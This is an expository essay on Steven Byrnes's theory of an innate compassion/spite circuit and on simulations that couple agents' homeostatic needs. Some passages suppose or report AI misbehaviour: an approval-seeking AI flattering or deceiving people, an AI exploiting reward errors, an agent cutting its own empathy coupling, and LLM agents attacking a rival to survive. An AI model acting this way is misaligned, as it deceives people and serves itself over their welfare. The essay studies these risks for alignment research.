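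Byrnes replied that the same person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what one is thinking about. His example is someone who says that Genghis Khan's killings were catastrophic but that he was a talented leader. Byrnes suggests that the parameter switches from enemy to friend halfway through the sentence. He expects that two groups of neurons, one representing friend and the other enemy, inhibit each other, as he says happens with hunger and fullness. People could then switch quickly between hatred and admiration but couldn't feel both at once. He added that some people take pride in being compassionate, which could also affect how they see an enemy.

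These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because almost any reaction to an enemy can fit if the parameter can change within a second or two. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went, and proposed an experiment in which researchers would prompt people to think alternately about a rival's good and bad qualities while measuring activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. If Byrnes was right, people should switch between the two expressions without showing both at once.

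Byrnes doubted that this would settle anything, because a mixed expression might mean either that both groups of neurons were active at once or that one became active very soon after the other. He acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and said that much of his earlier reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

### When the other person is thinking about you

The circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

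| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy Reward*: you want them to be happy | *Approval Reward*: you want them to feel good about you |
| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes once thought that the wish for approval had its own innate drive. He now thinks it comes from the compassion / spite circuit, because that circuit is most active when someone walks up and says "hey", starts a conversation or stares at you. At those moments they are probably thinking about you, so the feeling you read in them is often about you. A child who shows her father a drawing sees his face light up as he looks at her, and finds that rewarding. After many such moments, she wants him to be pleased with her in particular.

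Approval Reward could also explain why helping a friend often feels better than ending something unpleasant. While her friend lies on the ice in pain, the circuit gives the woman −0.4. When the pain stops, Sympathy Reward brings her back to 0. If the friend then looks up at her gratefully, with a feeling of +0.6, the same calculation gives the woman +0.3.

Byrnes's impression is that strong sympathy and a strong wish for approval often don't go together, even if one circuit produces both. He thinks the balance depends on which situations in a person's life activate the circuit. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who reacts to eye contact but barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision. Most of her rewards would come when someone was thinking about her, so she would care more about approval than about other people's welfare.

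He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may react strongly to people nearby but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them. As a result, they may care less about approval while feeling a more typical amount of compassion. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and other people with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked this.

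Very low arousal would weaken all four kinds of reward, and Byrnes favours this as an explanation of sociopathy. Arousal doesn't multiply hunger in the same way, so a sociopath would still have an ordinary appetite. This fits the earlier objection to the homeostatic program, that sociopaths have needs and vulnerable bodies like everyone else.

Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a superintelligence that makes people feel good by strapping them to tables on heroin drips. In humans, Approval Reward works against this because it leads people to take pride in respecting what others want. But an AI that wanted approval might flatter or deceive people to get it.

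### How well supported the circuit is

Byrnes is less confident in the compassion / spite circuit than in his accounts of attention and of how the brain reads other people's feelings, in which he is about equally confident. He also thinks he may have exaggerated how unified the circuit is. In the *Notes*, he suspects different groups of neurons handle friends and enemies, although he still believes sympathy and approval come from the same circuit.

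The anatomy is clearest for arousal, which Byrnes attributes to the locus coeruleus. This is a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. He suggests only that the neurons that would represent friend and enemy are probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus.

Animal behaviour provides limited evidence for the circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats free trapped companions, but says his mechanism isn't needed to explain them, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He has found no evidence on whether rats will make an effort to harm a rat they dislike.

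Much of his case therefore rests on how well the circuit fits everyday experience, which is weak support because he built the circuit partly to explain that experience. A complete map of the connections in a mouse brain, which he thinks researchers could produce within years, would be a better test. It could show whether any cells receive the right combination of signals, though researchers would still need to record from those cells to learn what they do.

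### Building the circuit without the spite

Byrnes wants to keep schadenfreude out of an AI, which would mean leaving out both of the circuit's rewards for enemies. He writes in the *Notes* that the obvious way is to keep the friend-or-enemy parameter positive for everyone. If it were +1 for the woman's enemy, his fall would give her −0.4, the same as her friend's fall would. Byrnes thinks an AI wouldn't need spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims would be reason enough.

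The circuit uses the agent's own feelings to read other people's, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognize it in a person. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to give the AI a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for it to recognize spite.

Byrnes leans toward having the AI watch a lot of video of people. Engineers would then look inside the network for its concepts of emotions and label them, much as they might do for its concept of a person. Those labels would also go out of date as the AI learned. But constantly updating them is risky too, because the AI may eventually find and exploit situations where the new labels are wrong.

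## Whom an innate social circuit leaves out or wrongly includes

Byrnes's circuit uses detectors, a learned predictor and a few multipliers rather than a definition of who deserves care, and any of these parts can produce errors. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as a false negative and strong concern for teddy bears as a false positive. These are errors only relative to some view of which beings matter. Byrnes doesn't try to settle which beings do, and notes that people disagree about this with each other and with their past selves.

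### Five ways to miss someone

Byrnes lists five ways that sympathy can fail to reach a person. Suppose a commuter walks past a man lying in a doorway, cold and in pain. If she read him correctly, she would score his state at −0.8. If she is also fairly well disposed toward him (+0.5) and moderately alert (0.5), the circuit gives her a reward of −0.2, enough to make her uncomfortable. The table shows how each failure would change that reward, again with invented numbers.

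| What happens | What goes wrong in the circuit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She is looking at her phone and doesn't notice him | No thought of him reaches the circuit | 0 |
| She notices him only as something to step around | The conspecific flag stays off | 0 |
| She takes him for the man who stole her bag | The friend-or-enemy value drops from +0.5 to −0.5 | +0.2 |
| She feels that he has nothing to do with her | Arousal drops from 0.5 to 0.05 | −0.02 |
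| She assumes that he is warm enough in his sleeping bag | She reads his feeling as −0.1 | −0.025 |

Selecting fails if she doesn't notice the man or doesn't see him as a person. Weighting fails if she thinks he is an enemy or unimportant, and reading fails if she thinks he is comfortable.

Byrnes is talking about a gut reaction, so she could look straight at a man and not see him as a person, even though she would certainly say he was human if asked. He suggests that the flag may stay off when someone's attention is on a person's deformities rather than their face, or when the person comes across as an automaton rather than someone with desires.

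Psychologists have used brain scans to look for something like this. The medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, usually becomes active when people look at other people but not at objects. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* describes research in which this area did not respond to members of groups that tend to arouse disgust, such as homeless people and drug addicts. The insula and amygdala became more active instead, which fits with disgust. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* describes the response to such groups as reduced rather than absent, and links the reduction to groups that people judge to be neither warm nor competent. The review also reports a weaker response among men with hostile sexist attitudes when they looked at sexualised women.

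These results are consistent with a flag that stays off, but they don't prove that it does. The medial prefrontal cortex belongs to the brain's learning system, whereas Byrnes expects the flag to be in the hypothalamus. The area might also be quiet because the participants weren't interested in what a homeless man was thinking, which would be closer to finding him unimportant. The insula and amygdala also respond to many things besides disgust.

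Whether people see someone as a person also depends on what they have been led to think about. *The Human Factor* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which participants answered questions about fictitious people, some of them "humanized" by the experimenters and others kept neutral. Questions about the humanized characters produced more activity than questions about the neutral ones across a wide network, including the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex and an area between the temporal and parietal lobes that is often active when people think about other minds. Because all the characters were invented, the difference came from how the experimenters presented them.

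Power may also affect whom a social circuit leaves out. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people in positions of power are more likely to treat their subordinates as objects. The paper suggests that someone who holds all the power in a relationship has less need to deal with the other person effectively, and so less reason to think about their mind. A very powerful AI could be in the same position toward almost everyone.

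### Why it pays to look away

These failures are not random, which makes them more damaging. Sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant for the agent, and the agent can end that unpleasantness either by relieving the pain or by stopping its own circuit from responding.

The commuter's discomfort is −0.2. If buying the man a hot meal would end it but require effort that counts as −0.1, her net gain would be 0.1. Crossing the street and thinking about dinner would also end it, with no effort, for a gain of 0.2. If her sympathy were twice as strong, the gains would be 0.3 and 0.4, and crossing the street would still give the larger gain. Byrnes has considered giving an AI more compassion than people have, but by this arithmetic that alone would not make it more likely to help than to look away.

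Stronger sympathy might even make things worse. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes says he expects that the more overwhelming the feeling is, the more appealing it becomes to shut the other person out. He compares other people's distress to litter in a park. Someone might pick up a single piece, but if there is a dumpster's worth, they will probably sit somewhere else. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says this can happen in compassion fatigue.

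The short-term predictor only partly closes this loophole. It can make a person afraid of a spider they can't see, but only while they are thinking about it, and an agent can learn to avoid thinking about whatever upsets it.

Looking away is the simplest strategy, but each of the other failures can serve the same purpose. The commuter might tell herself that the man is probably a thief, that he is not her concern, or that he likes sleeping outdoors. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, but he is puzzled about why they don't do them every time.

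Part of his answer is Approval Reward. People enjoy imagining that others admire them for their compassion. If this enjoyment is worth 0.15 to the commuter, her total gain from buying the meal rises to 0.25, which makes it a better option for her than crossing the street.

How well this works depends on whose approval she wants. Byrnes says some people take pride in compassion and others in viciousness. In the *Notes*, he points out that designers could choose whom an AI admires by using video classifiers to recognise particular people, whereas parents cannot choose whom their teenagers admire. The designers would still need to choose people who would disapprove if the AI ignored someone in trouble.

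Wanting approval can also give an agent a reason to stay away from people who need help. Byrnes discusses the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a blogger's joking name for a pattern in how people assign blame. People who get involved in a problem are blamed for not solving it completely, even if they made it better, while people who did nothing escape criticism. Byrnes explains this by how people judge one another's sympathy. If Alice spends time with Bob while he is suffering, onlookers can see whether she drops everything to help, and she risks looking heartless if she doesn't. If she is in another country, they learn nothing about her sympathy either way. An AI that wanted approval might similarly avoid finding out about harms that people would expect it to fix.

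Byrnes's answer also involves involuntary attention. Anxiety can make people keep thinking about something they would rather not think about, so the commuter may still be picturing the man when she gets home. People may also have a separate drive to think about and interact with others, which would make looking away less attractive. Byrnes suggests in the *Notes* that designers should probably give an AI a similar drive by rewarding it for paying attention to people.

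He supports both replies mainly with everyday experience and has not tested either in an AI. Neither the imaging studies nor the experiment with fictitious people measured whether participants looked away to spare themselves.

### Caring about things that can't be hurt

The detectors that miss a man in a doorway can also respond to things that aren't people. Byrnes thinks those in humans respond to charismatic animals. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in the 1940s that features typical of babies, such as large eyes and a big round head, evoke care even when they belong to an animal or a doll. People also see faces in electrical sockets, and some feel sorry for discarded cardboard boxes whose handles look like eyes.

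Robots can combine a lifelike body with lifelike movement. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, gave several groups of people a Pleo each, a robotic dinosaur with a childlike body that cries out when someone holds it upside down. After an hour of play, she asked them to attack it with an axe, and nobody would. They still refused when she said they could save their own dinosaur by destroying another group's. One person hit a dinosaur only after she threatened to have all of them broken.

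Everyone in the room knew that Pleo was a toy, but this was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and people may have been unwilling to look cruel or to break something expensive. Brain imaging gives some further support. When people watch someone kick or otherwise mistreat a robot, areas associated with empathy become active, as happens when they see a person being hurt. This reaction seems to depend on what is being damaged, since Avenanti and colleagues found that people responded to the sight of a needle going into a person but not into a tomato.

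Byrnes's real-life example of a false positive is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and tried to help it. If Lemoine was mistaken, as Byrnes thinks, written conversation was enough to mislead him, without a face or a body. Byrnes's theory can accommodate this, because Lemoine had talked with people all his life, and his predictor could have learned to respond to conversation itself.

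Culture may also affect what counts as a person. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Byrnes speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East until a gradual change between about 1300 and 800 BC. He thinks this could explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. Many other explanations are possible, including religious belief, but the suggestion shows how much he expects learning to change the responses that innate detectors trigger.

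In principle, an agent also has an incentive to create false positives, such as imagining that cheerful objects have feelings so that it can share their joy. Byrnes struggles to think of people doing this, and points out that we don't usually watch films where everyone is happy and successful throughout. He finds the opposite more common, as when someone has a nagging worry that insects are suffering in vast numbers, and their mind may build a story to explain the worry, whether or not the story is true. The involuntary attention that keeps the commuter from forgetting the man in the doorway can also lead to misplaced concern.

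Family feeling also relies on cues, since people can't sense who shares their genes. Growing up in the same household seems to serve as one. Unrelated children who were raised together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim rarely married one another as adults. A common explanation is that they had come to see each other as brothers and sisters. The same cue would also leave out siblings who grew up apart. The kibbutz evidence concerns sexual interest rather than care, and there were other reasons to marry outside the group, such as meeting new people during military service. But if closeness in childhood does influence whom people treat as family, an AI raised among a few engineers or in one household could form a similarly narrow idea of who its people are.

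### People without faces, and faces without people

An AI would probably know most of the people it affected only through text or numbers. For example, an AI helping a health service decide which clinics to close might read that one option would lead to 40 extra deaths a year. That sentence would not trigger a detector for faces or voices, so any sympathy would have to come from a predictor that had already learned to connect words like "deaths" with people.

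Byrnes believes such a connection can extend even to distant aliens. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines that an all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a series of deals. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing it does could affect him. He accepts. By the tenth day, Omega is offering his spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for the destruction of a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he refuses. The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they would probably never set off his detectors, but he says he would still feel real displeasure at the thought of their suffering.

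Omega's offer is a thought experiment, and most people would turn it down for several reasons, including a belief that mass murder is wrong. Sympathy for distant strangers is often much weaker than the story suggests. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, and that people may go numb unless one victim becomes vivid to them. Byrnes replied that a news report about an earthquake on the other side of the world is "several steps removed" from the signals that originally trained the circuit. He contrasted this with stage fright, where a speaker can look at one real face after another.

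The simplified circuit has no term for how many people are suffering. It takes in one feeling and produces one reward, so 40 deaths would not automatically count for 40 times as much as one. The AI might multiply in its reasoning, much as a person can decide to donate to the charity that saves the most lives. Its designers would then be relying on that reasoning as well as on the circuit.

A display can set off the detectors when nobody is there. This could begin during training, if the AI learns about people partly from video. The people crying in those videos will often be actors, and some may be computer-generated. If the AI's predictor treats them all alike, the AI will learn to care about characters as well as people. Human children mostly grow out of worrying about cartoon characters, but they also spend years with real people.

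Other people could exploit the mistake. Byrnes notes that you can manipulate someone who cares about your wellbeing by showing emotions, or faking them. Some robots already signal pain so that trainee dentists learn to drill more gently. A fraudster could use a similar display to get money or information out of a sympathetic AI. In the clinic example, the AI might respond more strongly to a chatbot that wrote "please don't close me down, I'm frightened" than to the 40 people who would die.

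Better detectors could prevent some of these errors. Byrnes is confident that ordinary machine learning can already recognise human speech well enough, and developers could train classifiers to separate live people from recordings or animals. Fixing the friend-or-enemy value at "friend" would stop the circuit from leaving out enemies. Neither change would make the AI think about the people a statistic represents, or stop it from persuading itself that they were doing fine. Developers can test a speech detector today, but they can't test whether it would lead to lasting concern for people, because nobody has built the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind.

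### When learning loosens the link to people

Suppose an AI starts out caring about the right people. It then has to go on caring about them while it learns.

In *Perils*, Byrnes describes one kind of learning that updates what an agent believes about the world and another that updates what it wants, so that its desires fit the reward function more and more closely. That fit can become too close, because a reward function that responds to happy people will contain mistakes, and an AI with enough experience may find them. The AI may come to prefer a wall of screens showing smiling faces to a town full of contented people if the screens earn more reward.

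Developers could try to prevent this by stopping the second kind of learning once the AI's desires looked right. Byrnes thinks switching it all off at a set time would be too crude. A more selective freeze also has problems, because the AI's beliefs would keep changing and the frozen predictor would be responding to patterns whose meaning had changed.

Suppose the predictor has learned to respond to the AI's concept of a patient with a strength of 0.875, like the toddler's response to her grandmother. After years of medical research, the AI thinks about patients mainly in terms of cell types and risk groups, and these thoughts activate only a fifth of the old pattern. In a simple predictor, the output would fall to 0.175. Thinking about patients would then hardly affect the AI, even though it would know more about them than before.

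In the *Notes*, Byrnes calls the choice between continuing and stopping the updates the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and says both options seem unacceptable to him. New technology could cause trouble either way, and he thinks hard philosophical thinking alone could make a frozen predictor outdated.

On his account, human brains compromise by letting the predictor learn only when the detectors indicate that someone is present. In an AI built the same way, the predictor could still learn the wrong thing from a convincing video. The AI's understanding might also change mostly while it was working alone, when the predictor could not adjust to the changes.

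Byrnes originally thought that pausing these updates was part of what made human social instincts kind, but he has partly changed his mind. In the *Notes*, he writes that pausing them produces things like phobias and risk aversion rather than niceness. He now thinks it matters more in the Omega story that the reward depends on the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. He leans toward letting an AI's reactions keep updating, roughly as people's do, and having it discuss its ideas with humans before anyone uses new technology. That would postpone some of the changes that could confuse the AI, but not the ones that come from thinking.

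Byrnes also hopes the AI would look ahead and protect the values it already had. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes, and an AI that cared about people might avoid experiences that would make it care less. But an AI that had left some people out would have the same reason to avoid experiences that might lead it to care about them.

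## How an agent with needs of its own comes to meet another's needs

The homeostatic program begins with an agent rewarded only for looking after itself, whereas Byrnes would build concern for other people into the reward function from the start. Researchers have simulated such self-interested agents, given them a hungry partner, and tested what makes an agent feed its partner.

### Reward as relief

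Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's brain works out its rewards from the state of its body. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the homeostatic drive, D, the body's distance from its set point. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, an artificial agent gets its reward in the same way:

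reward = β × (D now − D next)

The constant β only sets the scale. Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 0, its drive is the square of its energy level, and β is 100. Each meal adds 0.1 to its energy.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | +9 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

The same meal is worth nine times as much to a very hungry agent as to a slightly hungry one, and a full agent would do better not to eat it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's needs therefore determine which things are worth seeking, a choice that standard theory leaves to the designer.

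Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximising these rewards over time will also keep its body as close to the set point as it can, provided that it *discounts* later rewards, or gives them less weight. Without discounting, the agent would lose nothing by going hungry today and eating tomorrow, because the reward for recovering would exactly cancel the punishment for getting hungry. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, a punishment of 9 now and a reward of 9 one step later add up to −0.09, so the agent has a reason to eat promptly.

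The formula makes no reference to anyone else. Another agent matters to this one only if it can affect this one's energy.

### Sharing food through a mesh

The primatologist Frans de Waal found that when two brown capuchin monkeys sit on either side of a mesh and only one can reach food, that monkey will share it. Yoshida and Man built a very simple version of this situation in 2024 and extended it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

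The *possessor* has food and decides at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the *partner*, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. An agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step unless it eats, and an agent with Low energy stays Low until it eats. If either agent stays Low for ten consecutive steps, the episode ends and the simulation restarts.

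Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions, which differed in whether the possessor could perceive the partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted toward the possessor's own.

| Condition | Perceives the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
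| Affective | No | Yes | It passed food often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the partner was Low |

In the last two conditions, the researchers used *homeostatic coupling*, which means adding the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The coupling weight, w, was set to 0.5, so the partner's need counted half as much as the possessor's. Only these coupled possessors kept both agents going for long episodes. The cognitive possessor had the information it needed to help but no reason to use it. The affective possessor had a reason to help but couldn't tell when its partner had enough, so it kept giving.

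### When passing the food pays

A calculation for a single step shows how coupling changes the choice. In this task, Yoshida and Man defined the drive as −ln P, where P measures how desirable a state is. They set P to 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 for High and 3.00 for Low.

Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. Eating guarantees that the possessor will be High at the next step. Passing guarantees that the partner will be, but exposes the possessor to the 10% chance of becoming Low.

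- If the possessor eats, the combined drive will be 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or about 1.55.
- If it passes, its own expected drive will be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. Adding half of the partner's 0.05 gives about 0.37.

The drive before the choice is the same for both options, so the option that leaves the drive lower earns more reward. In this case, the possessor should pass. Repeating the calculation for every combination of states gives the following results.

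| Possessor | Partner | Drive after eating | Drive after passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |
| Low | Low | 1.55 | 3.02 | Eat |
| High | High | 0.22 | 0.37 | Eat |
| Low | High | 0.22 | 3.02 | Eat |

Without coupling, w is 0 and eating is the better choice in all four rows. A well-fed possessor will pass food to a hungry partner once w exceeds about 0.10, which is also the possessor's chance of going hungry. The two match because moving from Low to High is worth the same amount to either agent, so the possessor is comparing a certain benefit to the partner, multiplied by w, with a 10% risk of the same loss to itself.

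When both agents are hungry, the possessor eats first. It would feed an equally hungry partner before itself only if w were greater than 1. That order may be sensible if the possessor has to stay alive to help, but the designer of a patient-care robot would have to decide whether it should recharge before answering a call.

The calculation covers only one step, whereas the trained agents learned to maximise reward over many steps. It still roughly predicts what the possessors in the full condition did.

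### Fetching food and rescuing a partner

Yoshida and Man then made helping harder by placing the partner at the left end of a five-position corridor and the food at the right end. To help, the possessor had to pick up food, carry it the length of the corridor and hand it over instead of eating it on the spot. Each agent had an energy set point of 0, lost 0.003 units per step and gained 0.1 from a meal. The episode ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1.

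The possessor had plenty of time to deliver food. A meal lasts about 33 steps and a delivery takes about ten, including the walk back, while a partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps. But possessors in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not learn to deliver food, and their episodes stayed short. The coupled possessors did learn, but those that couldn't perceive the partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its energy varied widely.

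In the third task, both agents moved freely around a two-dimensional field, and either could collect, eat or share food. This task comes closest to vulnerability in the full sense, because an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and would starve unless the other brought it food. Random accidents could also disable an agent. Again, only coupled agents helped. In one example, an agent carries a food pellet to its immobile partner, which then starts moving again.

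Nobody programmed that sequence of actions. The researchers supplied the motive, and the agents learned the fetching and carrying for themselves.

### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent simple enough to analyze in detail. The agent plans without learning. It predicts how each course of action would affect its own internal state and picks the one with the best score. Sanyal's coupling weight, λ (lambda), plays the same role as w.

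In a one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it when λ is higher. Eating leaves the possessor with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. The threshold is much higher than the 0.10 in the mesh task mainly because the possessor here gives up a meal it could use, whereas a well-fed possessor in the mesh task ran a small risk of going hungry.

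Sanyal also built a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in the middle. With coupling, the agent fetched the food and delivered it on the ninth step. It ended with less energy than it did without coupling (0.605 versus 0.745), while the partner ended with more (0.27 versus 0.02). An agent that had access to the partner's state but no coupling behaved exactly like one with no access.

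That last result was inevitable. Sanyal acknowledges that when λ is 0, information about the partner cannot affect the agent's score, and that observation might support helping in a richer system. The runs were also deterministic, so repeating them under 64 random seeds confirmed only that they involved no randomness.

The more useful experiments interfered with the coupling but left the planner alone. The agent kept helping after a sham lesion, which served as a control. It stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off, and also when the coupling received a false reading of the partner's energy. Coupling therefore leads to help only if the agent has the right information about who needs it.

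Even a coupled agent did not always help. Sanyal varied the agents' *metabolic load*, meaning how much energy they used and how much they gained from food. Under low load, the agent helped at every tested value of λ from 0.25 to 1. Under medium and high load, it never helped within the 18 steps available, whatever the value of λ, so its behavior under heavy load looked the same as an indifferent agent's.

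Something similar may happen in animals. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that animals short of energy are less inclined to help others, and suggest that homeostatic reinforcement learning could explain it. The same tendency would be a serious weakness in an AI that people depended on, since a disaster that left people in need might also leave the AI short of power.

### Is coupling just a bonus for helping?

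Programmers can already make an agent helpful by rewarding it for helping. If coupling is only another way of doing that, the experiments provide little evidence about how care could arise from an agent's own needs.

For Yoshida and Man's agents, a line of algebra answers the question. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives:

reward = β × (fall in D_self) + w × β × (fall in D_partner)

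The first part is the agent's ordinary reward for looking after itself, and the second is a bonus for improving the partner's condition. The two descriptions are mathematically the same, so an agent trained under either would learn the same behaviour.

Sanyal argues that the newer agent differs because its planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress enters earlier, when the agent updates that internal state. Sanyal adds that cutting the connection between the partner's distress and the agent's internal state ends the helping but leaves the rest of the planner unchanged.

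The second argument doesn't separate the two designs, because deleting an explicit bonus would also end the helping and leave the planner unchanged. The first argument is accurate about where the partner's distress enters, but the planner then scores the result. One of the quantities it scores, which Sanyal calls body-budget error, is the agent's own distress plus λ times the partner's. That quantity has a weight of −0.4, so the score directly includes a penalty of 0.4 × λ × the partner's distress.

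That penalty has a small effect. In the one-step task, raising λ from 0 to 0.95 improves the score for passing, relative to eating, by 0.477. About 0.40 of this comes through *valence*, a measure of how well things are going for the agent, and about 0.02 comes through body-budget error. But Sanyal's program calculates valence partly from the same combined distress, so the partner's condition also affects the score indirectly, through valence.

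The longer route could matter in a more capable agent, though hardly in the way Sanyal would want, if that agent could switch off its coupling to the partner's distress. The simulated agents could not do this. An agent with an explicit bonus for the partner's welfare would predict that the partner would go hungry, and would count that against switching off the coupling. Sanyal's agent scores only its own future internal state, which would improve as soon as the partner's distress stopped reaching it. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to disconnect itself, much as Byrnes's commuter has a reason to cross the street.

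Experiments that explicitly reward agents for a partner's gains have produced the same split between knowing and caring. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents had no bodies or needs. The researchers had each agent weight its partner's points by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

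Agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' points almost never reached mutual cooperation. When both agents gave each other's points a weight (λ) of 0.6, they cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues expect the same pattern in any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's results. The pattern evidently doesn't require the agents to have needs of their own.

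They also found that an agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, earning nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, but by its own scoring, cooperating with a defector was worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting was worth only 1. An AI that cares about people should probably keep helping those who give nothing back, but one with a fixed weight like this would also give a fraudster whatever they asked for.

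### What needs do on their own

The agents without coupling are the best test of whether vulnerability leads to care. They didn't help their partners, even though they had needs, their bodies could fail, and a partner's starvation in Yoshida and Man's tasks ended the episode for both agents.

That is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that self-interest will lead a vulnerable agent to protect others, because the reward formula gave these agents a reward for relieving hunger but none for staying alive. In the mesh task, a possessor that eats at every step stays High, so its drive stops changing and its reward is 0 from then on. It therefore loses no reward if the partner starves and the episode ends.

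The agents also gave little weight to distant rewards. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling experiments in support of their view, but their argument concerns agents that plan over long periods and come to depend on reliable partners. In the field task, each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps, so a partner's help could eventually have saved its life. But with the discount Yoshida and Man used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%, so the agents had almost no reason to look after a partner who might rescue them one day.

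Foresight can partly replace concern for others as a reason to cooperate. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with a partner that copied its previous move, planning two rounds ahead rather than one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 95%. The agent already gave some weight to its partner's points (λ = 0.3). Planning further ahead had no such effect with partners whose behaviour didn't depend on the agent's. This kind of foresight would not lead an agent to help a newborn baby or a dying patient, who can't repay the help.

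Language models provide a looser test. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a limited supply of energy. The models used energy to generate text and gained it by answering questions. A model that ran out shut down until another model donated energy to it. When the instructions told each model to maximise its own energy, none donated in the main experiment. When the instructions told them to maximise the group's total, four of the five donated, and donations made up 29% of one model's actions. Nearly all the donated energy went to the two largest models, which ran out fastest, and some donors ran out themselves. The models faced the same danger of being shut down in both versions, so the difference in donations came from the goal in their instructions.

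Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, left out the goal. They placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food, and let them share what they had, attack each other or do neither. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83%, and GPT-4.1 did neither. When the situation was described as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 17%. The percentages suggest only about six trials per model, and newer models have since surpassed all of these. But agents with identical needs behaved in opposite ways, so the difference must have come from something else, most likely their training.

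One kind of agent seems to help others without needs-based coupling. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that seek the widest possible variety of future actions and situations, and reports that a basic form of altruism results. Christov-Moore and colleagues explain that one of these agents gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more, although its goal didn't mention the pet's welfare. But this happened when the designers had made the pet's situation part of what the agent represented, so the pet's movements added to the variety the agent was seeking.

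### Who chose the partner

In the main coupling experiments, the researchers handled nearly all of the selecting, reading and weighting themselves. They included only one other agent, so the first agent never had to pick out its partner. The simulation supplied the partner's true energy level, and the researchers set how much it counted. Yoshida and Man later had an agent learn to infer its partner's energy from outward signs, but they still chose which signs it read and how much its estimate counted.

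The coupling term needs only a number that represents distance from a set point, so it would work equally well with the wrong target, such as a phone battery. If a programmer connected the possessor to a phone instead of the partner, the possessor could learn to carry power to the phone while the partner starved.

With more than one possible target, the designer would have to make more choices:

D = D_self + w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂ + …

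The agent gives each person, animal or machine a weight, and a weight of 0 leaves its needs out. Because the agent adds up the weighted needs, forty starving people would count forty times as much as one. This is an advantage over the simplified version of Byrnes's circuit, which responds the same way to one death or forty. But if the agent gave each of a thousand people a weight of 0.5, their combined needs could outweigh its own by 500 to 1, and it might exhaust itself trying to meet them.

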